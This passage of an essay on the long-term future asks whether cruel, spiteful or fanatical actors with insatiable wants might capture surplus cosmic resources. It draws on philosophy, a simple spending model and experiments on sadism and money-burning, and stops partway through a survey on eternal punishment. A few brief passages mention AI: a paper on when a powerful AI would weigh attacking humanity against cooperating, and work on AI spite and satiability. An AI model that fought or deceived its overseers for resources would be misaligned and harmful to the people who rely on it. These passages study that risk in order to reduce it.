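# Malevolent, sadistic and fanatical actors with unbounded demand for resources

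## The worry about who will want the leftover resources

A civilization that survives the next few centuries and spreads beyond Earth could control the matter and energy of many star systems, far more than its members would need for long and comfortable lives. Philosophers and others who write about the long-term future have begun to ask who would want the rest. One worry is that those who want it most may include malevolent, sadistic and fanatical actors who would use it to make others suffer.

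Surplus resources are the matter, energy and territory left over once people have met their ordinary wants, above all those beyond Earth. Ordinary wants are mostly satiable, so more resources soon stop serving them better. Once a house is warm, for example, another heater adds nothing. An unbounded want is one that more resources always serve better. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of someone who wants more and more shrines to his own image. An unbounded want is linear if each extra unit counts as much as the one before, as it does for someone who values 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000. Unbounded wants need not be bad, since someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible also has a use for every galaxy.

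### Where the question came from

The concern about cruelty came first. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argued that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits contributed to some of history's greatest catastrophes, and that such a person with advanced technology could do permanent damage. Their extreme case is an immortal Hitler or Stalin with his mind uploaded to a computer, obedient AI and nobody left to restrain him. They called the support for a link between malevolent leaders and broad dangers such as war and corruption "fairly weak". *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short, undated profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises their essay and adds that the size of the problem is unclear and that very little work on it exists.

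In August 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse discussed surplus resources in a few paragraphs of a long essay on whether a future society will aim at good outcomes at all. They agree that most resources would go to whichever wants fade most slowly, but deny that those wants must be kind ones. They are responding to the argument that selfish people soon run out of things to buy, while concern for others can absorb any amount of money, so very rich people with even a weak wish to do good would end up spending nearly everything on it. They estimate that today's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their wealth without touching the principal, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. This is weak evidence about people a million times richer, and MacAskill and Moorhouse present it as such.

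In February 2026, David Althaus and co-authors published a much longer essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. It moved the focus from cruel individuals to people who think cruelty is righteous, and brought the two earlier concerns together. The essay describes moral ambitions that no victory would satisfy, and warns that fanatics with only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering. These three works come from a small circle. The 2026 essay shares an author with the first, cites the second, and thanks Baumann for comments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent authors would be.

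### The argument in six steps

Put together, the pieces make an argument of roughly this shape:

1. A civilization that survives and keeps advancing will have a vast surplus of matter, energy and territory, most of it beyond Earth.
2. Most wants are satiable, so most people will soon have little use for more.
3. Some wants are unbounded. The people who hold them gain from every further star system, and will try hardest to get it.
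4. Some of these people are cruel, spiteful or fanatical, and would use what they got to make others suffer.
5. The ordinary ways in which people acquire things, such as purchase, first occupation, treaty and force, may not stop them. If holding territory is much cheaper than taking it, their neighbours may not be able to stop them later either.
6. Even a small share of the surplus in such hands could do great harm, perhaps enough to outweigh much of the good that everyone else does with the remainder.

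The next section, *Which harmful wants grow with resources*, covers steps 2 and 3. The four sections after that cover step 4. They discuss experiments and surveys about the wish to harm, fanaticism and strong moral conviction, ideologies that claimed the whole world, and whether abundance would weaken these motives. Three sections cover step 5. They discuss malevolent traits among leaders, whether ruthless actors win competitions for resources, and acquisition rules, which are the rules and practices that determine who gets to own or control unowned things. *Whether a small cruel share could outweigh a benign majority* covers step 6. The sections on protecting beings inside distant holdings and on keeping such actors from control discuss remedies.

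Step 1 has no section of its own because there is less to dispute about it if humanity survives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once AI has automated the economy, the people who decide how society goes will be millions or even billions of times richer than their counterparts today. The worry does not apply if humanity dies out or stagnates.

The link between steps 3 and 4 is questionable because it requires the same people to be both cruel and insatiable. A sadist who wants a few dozen victims would do them terrible harm, but he would have no use for a second solar system. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors concede that most malevolent people's wants seem self-centred and opportunistic, and that others could probably buy them off. They are more worried about fanatics, because fanatics' aims are more likely to be systematic and to grow with the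 means available.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer some reassurance. Few people today have cosmic ambitions, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Their rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with near-linear wants as among people in general, even after allowing for great wealth giving many other kinds of people such wants. The guess has no data behind it, though, and a mostly altruistic group could still contain a few people of the kind described in step 4.

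Whether a few would matter depends on step 6. Forethought's essay describes a parallel case involving threats rather than cruelty. If groups with different values bargain by threatening to do what the other side most hates, and sometimes carry out the threats, then a small fraction of resources spent this way could cancel most of the value of the future. This holds on moral views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, or if suffering takes fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for it. Someone who rejects both conditions has much less reason to worry about a small share of resources.

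### Cruelty, spite and fanaticism

Malevolence is a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, the well-being of others, and people have it to different degrees. Many people enjoy a political opponent's minor mishap, but very few would kill a former friend just to consolidate power. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people at that extreme. They identify such people by four correlated personality traits, which psychologists call the dark tetrad: narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism.

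Sadism is the enjoyment of causing or watching others' suffering, as when a prison guard prolongs a beating because he likes it. Spite is a willingness to accept a loss to make someone else worse off, as when a landowner pays for a high wall whose only use is to darken a neighbour's windows. The landowner may get no pleasure from this and may just be unable to stand the neighbour having the light.

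Ideological fanaticism is closer to a way of believing than to a personality. It combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a readiness to use any means. The Islamic State, which murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety, had all three. A fanatic may dislike cruelty and may be unselfish enough to die for the cause. The danger comes from combining fanaticism with retributivism, the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. *David Althaus's Shortform*, a note that preceded the long essay, contrasts a sadist, who may enjoy inflicting suffering, with a fanatic, who may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers and may count most of humanity among them.

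A digital mind is a mind running on a computer, such as an emulation of a person's brain that its owner can copy a million times overnight. Nobody knows whether such a mind could suffer. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history, such as the risk that a tyrant keeps billions of digital copies of his enemies in permanent pain. An s-risk is "agential" if someone intends the harm, as the tyrant does.

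### Harm as the aim and harm as a by-product

Suppose a nature lover fills a thousand barren planets with forests and animals. Many of the animals will starve or be eaten, but the nature lover wanted forests and might well accept a version in which the animals suffer less. Now suppose a retributivist fills one planet with digital copies of heretics in torment. He would not accept a version with less suffering, because the torment is what he wanted.

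Althaus and his co-authors argue that cases like the retributivist's will matter more as technology advances. Most deaths so far have come from disease, hunger, accident and old age, not from what anybody wanted. Technology lets people prevent such deaths, and infection and starvation kill far fewer people than in 1800. A civilization near the limits of possible technology would have great control over its surroundings, so the values of its powerful members would increasingly determine what happens. Intended harm would then plausibly become the largest kind, although natural and accidental harm is much larger now. Althaus made a related point in a forum comment, where he said that when nobody needs a job and goods are abundant, disagreements may be about ultimate values and much less about practical policy.

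This argument is persuasive for harms that everybody would like to be rid of, such as malaria. It is less persuasive for harms that nobody wants but somebody profits from, because greater control over the world removes those harms only if somebody with power cares about them. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer, but technology increased the suffering because it made meat cheaper and the animals could not object. Digital workers might be in an even worse position, since their makers could design them never to complain.

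So it is far from obvious that intended harm will be the larger kind, but it is harder to bargain away. If treating digital minds better takes few resources, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, a minority who care about them could pay an indifferent majority to do it. A factory owner can accept that deal and keep the factory, but the retributivist would have to give up what he built the place for. If he is also a fanatic, he may see the offer as an invitation to betray his principles.

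Conquest falls somewhere between the two. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the Mongols did not need to think their enemies evil to slaughter them. They wanted an empire and had a method of warfare that nobody could resist. On this view, the danger is a large imbalance of power, whatever the powerful believe. The reply was that a pure conqueror has no reason to inflict extreme suffering forever and would in principle be open to trade and compromise. That seems right about the very long run, where a conqueror who has won can stop, but it is a weaker answer to the historical example.

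The 2026 essay's tally of atrocities counts deliberate mass killing, which is a wider category than killing for its own sake. The tally includes the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the 1930s, on the ground that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It leaves out the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, as the unintended result of delusional farming theories. It also leaves out the famines of British India, which killed 25 to 30 million. These judgments about intent are defensible, but they do not show whether the killers wanted suffering for its own sake or land, obedience and revenge. Only the first motive would clearly persist after the killers had won.

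## Which harmful wants grow with resources

Whether a cruel motive still matters after its holder has won depends on what he would do with more resources. In a simple model, a want that barely affects someone's behaviour today could account for nearly all his spending if he became rich enough.

### A small want and a large fortune

Suppose a man has wealth W and divides it between his own consumption, c, and some further aim, on which he spends z. His satisfaction is

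ln(c) + k·z

where ln is the natural logarithm. It rises more and more slowly, so going from 10 units of consumption to 20 pleases him exactly as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The number k is the value he puts on each unit he spends on the aim, and it stays the same however much he has already spent.

When he consumes c units, one more unit of consumption is worth about 1/c to him, and one more unit spent on the aim is worth k. He spends on himself until c reaches 1/k, where the two values are equal, and spends everything beyond that on the aim. If k is 0.001, he switches at 1,000 units.

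| Wealth | Spent on himself | Spent on the aim | Share spent on himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |

Anyone watching him at a wealth of 100 would conclude that he cared only about himself, but he has the same values at 1,000,000. The numbers would also be the same whether z paid for famine relief, torturing his enemies or spreading a creed.

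The size of k matters little once he is very rich. If he cared a tenth as much about the aim, he would keep 10,000 units for himself, but at a wealth of 1,000,000 he would still spend 99% on the aim. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a benign case. A planner cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat and slightly about animals. She permits factory farming while her society is poor, but at some level of wealth she starts to discourage it, provided she cares about animals "at least a tiny little bit". The paper concludes that in an extremely rich world, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. The same arithmetic is a reason to worry about even slight cruelty. However, the paper limits its conclusion to values that meet little opposition except over their cost, and people plainly oppose cruelty for other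 reasons.

A person with one unbounded want will never have enough, even if most of his wants can be satisfied. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes this point about people before applying it to AI. Nobody wants more oxygen than he can breathe, but someone who also wants a better world always has a use for more resources.

The result depends heavily on the linear term in the formula. If the man's satisfaction were ln(c) + 0.001·ln(z), so that the aim lost its appeal as quickly as consumption does, he would spend about 0.1% of his wealth on it however rich he became. (That might still be a lot, since 0.1% of a galaxy of a hundred billion stars is a hundred million stars.) The result also depends on what else he wants. If he had two linear aims, a kind one with a k of 0.002 and a cruel one with a k of 0.001, he would spend his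 whole surplus on the kind one. So the model gives little reason to fear ordinary people with vindictive moments, as long as they have some other lasting aim that they care about more.

In the model, selfish people would still use the surplus. With k at zero, the man would spend all 1,000,000 units on himself, but each additional unit would benefit him less, so he would have little reason to fight for the last 900,000.

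### What the very rich do now

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same argument as this model, but in words. They argue that the surplus goes to whichever wants weaken most slowly as resources grow, and that these need not be benevolent. Some of the linear wants they describe are purely selfish. Someone might value 2,000 identical blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies the way other people collect stamps.

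The billionaire figures in Forethought's essay are a rough test of the hopeful version, in which the further aim is charity. Billionaires give away about 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% real return.

That rate sounds low, but by itself it is compatible with much greater generosity later. Take a billionaire with an income of $50 million who gives away 6% and keeps $47 million. If the model describes him, he would also keep $47 million at any higher income, so at $500 million he would give away about 91%. But people with ten times a typical billionaire's wealth already exist, and if the model is right, they should be giving away most of their income now. MacAskill and Moorhouse report very little correlation between wealth and the share that people give, and perhaps a negative one within rich countries. Bostrom and colleagues put the average rate for the ten richest Americans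 at about 10%. The model could still hold if the richest people care less about charity to begin with, which is possible, since people who give their money away have less of it.

Billionaires are very unlikely to spend the other 94% on food, clothes and housing. Much of it presumably stays invested, where it may pay for charity one day but also keeps them in control of their companies and high in the wealth rankings. That fits the claim that wants that fade slowly as wealth grows need not be altruistic. There is no evidence in the figures that billionaires spend their surplus on hurting people.

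### Why moral aims are hungrier than selfish ones

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) argues that moral aims generally use more resources than selfish ones. It supposes that most selfish people would be happy with a galaxy or two, and that a frugal one might manage with a single solar system. Most egoists don't care about distant galaxies, but a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible wherever it occurs, sees an empty galaxy as an enormous waste.

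They cite Carl Shulman for this, and seem to mean Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), a paper about when a powerful AI would fight humanity and when it would cooperate. Shulman argues that this depends on how much the AI expects to gain from cooperating compared with an attack that might fail. Among other things, Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands humans could satisfy with few resources. An AI that wanted one warehouse full of computers would have little reason to risk a war for a second, and much the same is true of a would-be tyrant who wants a palace.

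Moral aims can demand more resources than personal pleasures, which are limited by a person's one body and waking hours. An aim about what the world should contain does not have to be experienced by anyone, so it need not weaken with distance or repetition. But this is true of only some moral aims. Someone whose morality consists of telling the truth and keeping promises does not need vast resources to do so. Selfish wants can also be insatiable, as with the man who wants 2,000 copies of himself. The wants that grow with resources are therefore those for which each further instance of something is worth as much as the first, whoever holds them and for whatever reason.

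People with such wants should also take bigger risks. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay about how AI-driven abundance might reduce conflict, considers two parties who face a thousandfold growth in what there is to share. If each starts with half a unit, sharing equally gives each of them 500 units, and a successful grab might give one of them 900. For a party with logarithmic wants, the extra 400 units add little to the gain from sharing, so he should refuse the grab if it carries more than about an 8% risk of leaving him with only his original half unit. With linear wants, he should accept a risk of up to about 44%.

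### Spite, sadism and revenge

Harmful motives differ greatly in whether they grow with resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing future suffering, distinguishes several kinds of spite in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. It thinks that a general wish to do great harm to anybody at all is rare in humans, that spite towards outsiders is more widespread, and that vengefulness is ubiquitous.

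The simplest case is spite against a single rival. Suppose a man's satisfaction equals his own gain minus twice his rival's gain. If he can destroy one unit of the rival's resources by giving up one of his own, he will keep doing so until all 100 of the rival's units are gone. More resources would then be of no use against the rival, who has nothing left to lose.

This limit rises if the rival can recover. Suppose the rival hides 10 units, and they double every decade. The man must then use another 10 units every decade to keep him at that level, or more if he waits. In a civilization that is spreading through space, most rivals would be growing. The limit also depends on what the rival wants. The neighbour behind the landowner's wall wanted light, and he had a limited number of windows to darken. A utilitarian wants happiness in every galaxy, so someone who hated him enough could find something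 to spoil in every galaxy. Spite also makes war more acceptable to the man. If he counts his rival's losses as equal to his own gains, he considers himself no worse off after a war that destroys 50 units on each side.

Sadism pursued for enjoyment is a form of personal consumption. A sadist can attend to only a few victims at once and may get bored. Historically, he has also had to find victims and keep them from escaping or fighting back. Bostrom and colleagues explain how digital minds could remove this last difficulty. If such minds can suffer, a sadist could create his own victims. Creating vast numbers of them may become inexpensive, and on fast computers a large amount of suffering could take place in a short time.

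Attention and boredom still limit a sadist who can create victims. If he had a billion, he could watch only a few, and for most of them it would make no difference to him whether they existed. His want becomes unbounded only if he also changes himself, for instance by making thousands of copies that each enjoy the spectacle, or if he values suffering that nobody watches. It is unknown how many sadists are like that. Even a satiable want can lead to enormous harm when victims take few resources to create. If a digital victim took a millionth of a unit of resources, a sadist who never used more than 1,000 units on his own desires could create a billion of them without needing or wanting a second solar system.

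Ordinary vengeance usually has two limits, according to Althaus and his co-authors: most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and they do not want the punishment to be extreme or permanent. Fanaticism can remove both limits. Fanatics may consider everyone who disagrees with them guilty, and they may want the punishment to last forever. Eternal punishment creates unbounded demand for resources even if the number of prisoners never changes, because running a prison takes energy and each additional star would keep it running for longer.

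The number of prisoners may also grow. Althaus and his co-authors describe "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to prove their commitment through ever more extreme measures, as in the Terror of the French Revolution and Mao's Cultural Revolution. Anyone who proposed only executing heretics might look soft, and the definition of heresy could keep widening so that there was always somebody left to punish. They call this scenario far-fetched. Something like it has happened on a small scale, although the Terror lasted less than two years and ended with the execution of the people running it.

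A better reason to think that revenge is bounded is that a retributivist wants wrongdoers to suffer but need not want there to be any wrongdoers. Most retributivists would surely prefer a world without murderers to one with a million justly tortured murderers. A retributivist therefore has no reason to create wrongdoers, though a sadist might create victims. Someone who did create people in order to condemn them would care about their pain rather than about what they deserve. Real vengeance may not follow this logic. Center on Long-Term Risk cites a review of research which found that people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence, so the desire for revenge may persist after punishment stops being useful.

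### Status and creeds

In another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a man wants more galaxy-sized works of art than his rival. His want is unbounded but relative, so he can never have enough as long as the rival keeps building. If both double their collections, neither is better off, and neither would lose anything by agreeing to stop at ten each. Such contests waste resources but don't require anyone to suffer. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* observes that, after a vast expansion, large differences in wealth could continue while everybody lived well. It makes an exception for people who value power over others, since they need somebody to have power over.

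Most people's desire for power seems to diminish quickly as they gain it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. That is plausible for typical people, but they seldom try to become dictators. For someone who always wants more subjects, digital minds would remove the shortage of subjects, just as they would remove the shortage of victims for a sadist.

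Fanatics who believe their ideology must govern everything will want more resources until it does. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who wrote that fanaticism "never sleeps: it is never glutted". Bentham argued that conscience opposes greed and lust but supports fanaticism. Althaus and his co-authors add that most people settle for what is good enough, but fanatics are more likely to maximize, and ultimately to want every atom in the universe arranged as their ideology demands.

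Whether a creed's followers want ever more resources depends on what the creed demands. If it demands only that nobody anywhere blaspheme, an empty galaxy already meets that demand, and the believers have no use for it unless somebody else is about to settle there. They would want control over other people's settlements, which could be just as dangerous, but they could tolerate a mostly empty universe. If the creed demands as many worshippers as possible, they want the empty galaxies too. If it also demands as many sinners as possible in torment, which few creeds have taught, its followers would have the linear cruel aim from the model.

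Some creeds may make people's wants steeper than linear, so that each extra unit of resources counts for more than the last. Someone who believes that the whole world must submit would see half the world as much less than half a success. Suppose he values a share of the world at the square of that share. Half is then worth 0.25 to him and a 30% chance of everything is worth 0.30, so he would rather gamble on total conquest than accept a safe half. Someone with linear wants would take the half. This makes such a believer far worse to live alongside than a greedy person. A later section covers ideologies that did claim the whole world.

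### Whether anyone wants a galaxy

People may not have the wants described above. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of between 10^18 and 10^20 reachable stars, if no other civilization has settled them. Few people could say how much they would give up to get 10^20 stars rather than 10^18, and few would give the same answer a week later. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that values on this scale are very unusual today. They describe people as having "a bunch of things they like", including their own power, and wanting more of those.

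*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) extends the doubt to whole civilizations. If extra material brings less and less benefit, perhaps nobody has a reason to colonize an entire galaxy, which would explain why astronomers have seen no sign of aliens. This supports the objection only weakly, because there may be no aliens to see, and because the explanation requires wants to fade in every faction of every advanced civilization. A single faction that kept wanting more could fill a galaxy by itself.

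Defenders of the worry can make the same reply about humans. If 999 people in a thousand have no opinion about who gets the distant stars, the remaining one will meet little competition for them. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* suggests that people who value spreading for its own sake will probably colonize more of space than people who would hate to pollute it. It also sets out a counter-argument, which draws on something Carl Shulman wrote in 2012. People who want as many rich and happy lives as possible have almost as much reason to grab territory first and use it later as people who value spreading for its own sake, so they need not lose out. This is good news for altruists with large ambitions, but it applies equally to sadists with large ambitions and doesn't help people without such ambitions.

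The number of such people could also rise as wealth grows. Few people on an ordinary salary have seriously considered whether they want a private island, but some do once they can afford one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that long reflection with the help of AI might lead more people to adopt linear views.

So the objection probably reduces the number of people to worry about, but not to zero. It is stronger against the model's assumption that harmful wants grow in a straight line with resources. Nobody has observed a person's cruelty over a millionfold range of wealth, and the most powerful tyrants in history ruled only part of one planet. A desire to hurt more people that seems as strong at the hundredth prison as at the first might fade long before the first star system. This doubt applies less to creeds. A believer whose scripture requires the whole universe to submit can keep following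 the text even if his feelings don't grow with his territory.

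## What experiments and surveys show about the wish to harm

Direct evidence on cruelty comes from experiments with small stakes, which vary by far less than a factor of a million. Psychologists have used insects, loud noise and hot sauce, and economists have used sums of money about the price of a lunch. These studies give a rough idea of how many people will harm a stranger for no gain, and what they will give up to do it. It is much harder to tell whether the same people would want more victims if they could have them.

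### Sadism in the laboratory

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, asked 71 psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. Students who chose killing got three live pill bugs, in cups labeled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and a modified coffee grinder to drop them into. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, but the machine made a convincing crunching sound.

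About 27% of the students chose to kill and another 27% chose to help. They also filled in a questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". Students who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average student and one who outscored five-sixths of the group, had about twice the odds of choosing to kill. Among high scorers, those who killed reported much more pleasure afterwards than those who did not. Low scorers reported about the same pleasure whether or not they killed. The link between scores and job choice is uncertain, though. When Buckels and her co-authors left gender and fear of bugs out of the analysis, the p-value rose to 0.10, which means that if there were no real link, chance would produce one at least that strong about one time in ten.

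Students who killed more bugs also enjoyed it more, but this is weak evidence that cruelty grows with opportunity, because some students stopped after one or two bugs and those who continued were presumably the ones enjoying it. The review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes a cleaner test, in which the experimenters told people to begin by grinding either one bug or five. Those who began with five showed the more favourable change in mood. So the desire to kill seems to grow with killing, at least between one bug and five, though people may also have just been getting used to an unpleasant task.

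In a second experiment, Buckels and colleagues had another 71 students play a game of reaction speed against an opponent who did not exist. Before each round, both sides chose how loud a blast of noise the loser would hear. The imaginary opponent always chose zero, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. Some students could deliver a blast just by pressing a key. The others had to count how often a certain letter appeared in a few paragraphs of nonsense text before each blast.

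When blasting took no work, psychopathy and sadism correlated with harsher blasts (0.62 and 0.57), and narcissism did too, but less strongly. When it took work, only sadism clearly predicted who would do the counting (0.40, against 0.22 for psychopathy). The paper concludes that only sadists will work for the chance to hurt an innocent person, but the evidence is thin. Once the analysis controlled for the other dark traits, the result for sadism was only marginal (p = 0.08), and the reported statistics imply that this analysis used about 27 people. That is too few to be confident that 0.40 and 0.22 are really different. The conclusion would be important if it were right, because it would separate people who want others to suffer from people who merely don't mind.

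The general link between sadism and unprovoked aggression has much better support. Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, ran eight studies with 2,255 people in total. Participants decided, for example, how much harsh noise to play into someone's headphones, or how much hot sauce a person who hated spicy food had to eat. People with higher sadism scores did more harm, even after controlling for impulsivity, general aggressiveness and other dark traits. They often did as much harm to innocent people as to people who had insulted them.

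David Chester describes one study in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The researchers told half the participants that their noise blasts had given the other person a painful migraine, and told the rest that the blasts had been only a little annoying. Sadists enjoyed themselves more than other people did only if they believed they had caused a migraine. If they thought the noise had done no harm, they enjoyed it less than other people did. Sadists therefore seem to want the pain itself, not just the chance to be aggressive, but believing in the pain is enough. The opponent in the earlier noise game did not exist and the bugs survived, so a sadist might need no real victims if he had convincing fakes and didn't know they were fake.

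The pleasure was also short. Soon after the act, sadistic participants reported more sadness and anger. Chester's SPSP article compares this to drinking: people may treat a hangover with another drink, and sadists may treat their low mood by looking for another victim. This is a conjecture, since the studies measured mood soon after the act and did not track whether people looked for new victims. If it is right, sadism is like hunger, which keeps returning but does not grow from year to year. An immortal sadist of this kind would hurt far more people in total than a mortal one, but no more in any one year. He might also build up a tolerance, as drinkers do, and need to do more harm each time, but an hour-long experiment cannot detect that.

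More recent work relies mostly on self-reports. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, people read descriptions of harm and rated their feelings about it and their willingness to do something similar. For harm in general, sadism scores had correlations of a little over 0.4 with willingness but only about 0.2 with pleasure. In 2025 the psychology news site PsyPost reported on a study that linked sadistic pleasure most strongly to coldheartedness, an emotional detachment that forms part of psychopathy. The questionnaires may pick up indifference as well as enjoyment, which matters here because an indifferent person has no reason to look for victims.

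### Paying to make someone poorer

Economists measure spite with games in which a player can destroy someone else's money and gets nothing for it. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, seated four people at a time behind screens and let them build up winnings by betting. Two of the four, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, got a larger allowance and a bonus, and ended up with about £11 on average, compared with about £6 for the other two. Everyone could then "burn" the other players' money, paying between 2p and 25p per pound destroyed, depending on the session.

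In the main round of sessions, 62.5% of players burned something, and the average player lost nearly half of what he had. The price of burning made almost no difference up to 10p. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25p to nearly stop burning, but it only reduced it. One rule may have encouraged burning. About 30% of the burners finished with negative balances, which the experimenters raised to zero, so a player who saw this coming could burn for free. Zizzo and Oswald checked for this and found little sign that it had affected the results.

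Most players burned the richest person's money at least as heavily as the next richest person's, and players without the bonus considered whether others had deserved their money. This seems more like a complaint about unfairness than malice. Someone who burns others' money to close a gap has no reason to continue once it has closed.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove that motive. Forty students at Tilburg University worked in anonymous pairs, rating magazine advertisements for pay, and both members of a pair could expect to earn the same. After each round, each could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings, at no cost and for no gain. In the open version, the victim knew what his partner had done. In the hidden version, chance also destroyed some money, so a player who had destroyed money could usually blame bad luck. Players destroyed money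 in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one.

Overall, players in the hidden version destroyed 20.4% of what they could have. Dividing this by the share of players who destroyed anything shows that those players destroyed about half the maximum on average. This may mean that people limit their spite even when it is free and deniable. Some players may also have held back to avoid giving themselves away, because chance alone could not have caused very large losses.

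In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had pairs play a game only once, so that no one could take revenge in a later round, and charged players for destroying their partner's money. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such games, reports that destroying five units cost one unit, and that 25.8% of players paid to do so in the hidden version and 10% in the open one.

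These figures are fairly typical. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed someone else's earnings about 30% of the time. They did so less often when others could observe them and, in the money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, when they had to pay. The weak effect of price in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment therefore does not hold generally.

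### Spite or fear

Thirty per cent probably overstates the share of people who like to see others lose. A player who expects his partner to burn his money may burn the partner's first, or at the same time, without being spiteful. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56% of those who destroyed money expected their partner to do the same, compared with 86% in the open version.

Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, designed an experiment to separate spite from retaliation and dislike of inequality. Each of 300 Czech and Slovak students had the chance to burn, or destroy, 30 crowns (a little over a euro) of a partner's 60, for free. They also had to decide whether to burn if the partner had burned, and whether to burn if the partner had not. In another part, they could burn the money of someone who was better off and could not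 burn anything. A spiteful player would burn every time. A player who only wanted to retaliate would burn only against a partner who had burned, and one who only disliked inequality would also burn the richer bystander's money.

Only five of the students (1.7%) burned every time. Another 45.3% never burned in the situations that defined the types, and 45% burned only in response to burning. About 6% seemed to care about equality. Staněk and his co-authors also did not find the usual difference between hidden and open versions, although their sample gave them a 93% chance of detecting an effect as big as Abbink and Herrmann's.

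Other one-sided games, in which the victim cannot strike back, give mixed results. Jeon and Mago list two experiments in which 11% and 15.5% of players still destroyed money, and two in which hardly anyone did. In one of the last two, by Abbink and de Haan, players could pay to knock out a partner and wipe out his earnings. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this option, but nobody used it when only one did. In a similar game by Simunovic and colleagues, most people who had chosen to strike first switched to a defensive option when they had one. But fear of being struck cannot explain all the destruction. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo put only one randomly chosen player's decision into effect, so striking first protected nobody, yet almost half the players still destroyed others' money. Most of them seemed to be trying to make incomes more equal.

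Perhaps between 0% and 15% of people will make a harmless and equally well-off stranger poorer just because they want to. Some of them may only want to end up with more than the stranger. Staněk and his co-authors count that as spite too, but that wish is satisfied once they are ahead.

The behaviour also changes a great deal with the setting. Jeon and Mago describe a series of experiments by Bauer and colleagues, with more than 10,000 participants, in which destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to one person. In another experiment, destruction fell almost to zero when the instructions described the money as the group's common property. Giving people something else to do at the same time also reduced it, so boredom may explain some of the destruction. In a third, 22% of people who had not hugged beforehand destroyed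 money, compared with none of those who had. Scarcity also seems to matter, as a later section discusses. A motive that depends this much on the setting is unlikely to create lasting demand for star systems. A few people in each experiment may still have a steadier wish to harm that doesn't show up in the averages.

### What happens when the stakes rise

Almost any harm is cheap for a very rich person, and games in which players can destroy other people's money for free crudely imitate that position. Only five of 300 students were consistently spiteful in such games, which is somewhat reassuring. But each could do only about a euro's worth of damage to one person at a time, and losing a euro is not much like suffering, so causing that loss might not satisfy a sadist.

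The stakes in these games are a more serious problem than the price of doing harm. In their review's section on costs and endowments, Jeon and Mago compare different prices of harm, and real money with hypothetical money, but not small sums with large ones. They cite Masclet and Rebière, who found that people destroyed slightly less when the money was real and otherwise behaved in much the same way. That helps us judge whether people mean what they do in a laboratory, but it does not show what they would do with a hundred times as much money.

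Suppose one player would lose interest in hurting a stranger after costing him £1,000, and another would never lose interest. They would behave identically in an £11 game. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a man with a cruel linear aim, as in the previous section's model, could look harmless in every experiment described so far.

### Punishment without end

Unlike the games, a survey reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* covered harm with no upper limit. In it, 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia rated, on a seven-point scale, the statement that if hell does not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". They also rated two similar statements: that there should be a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and that they would create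 such a system if they could.

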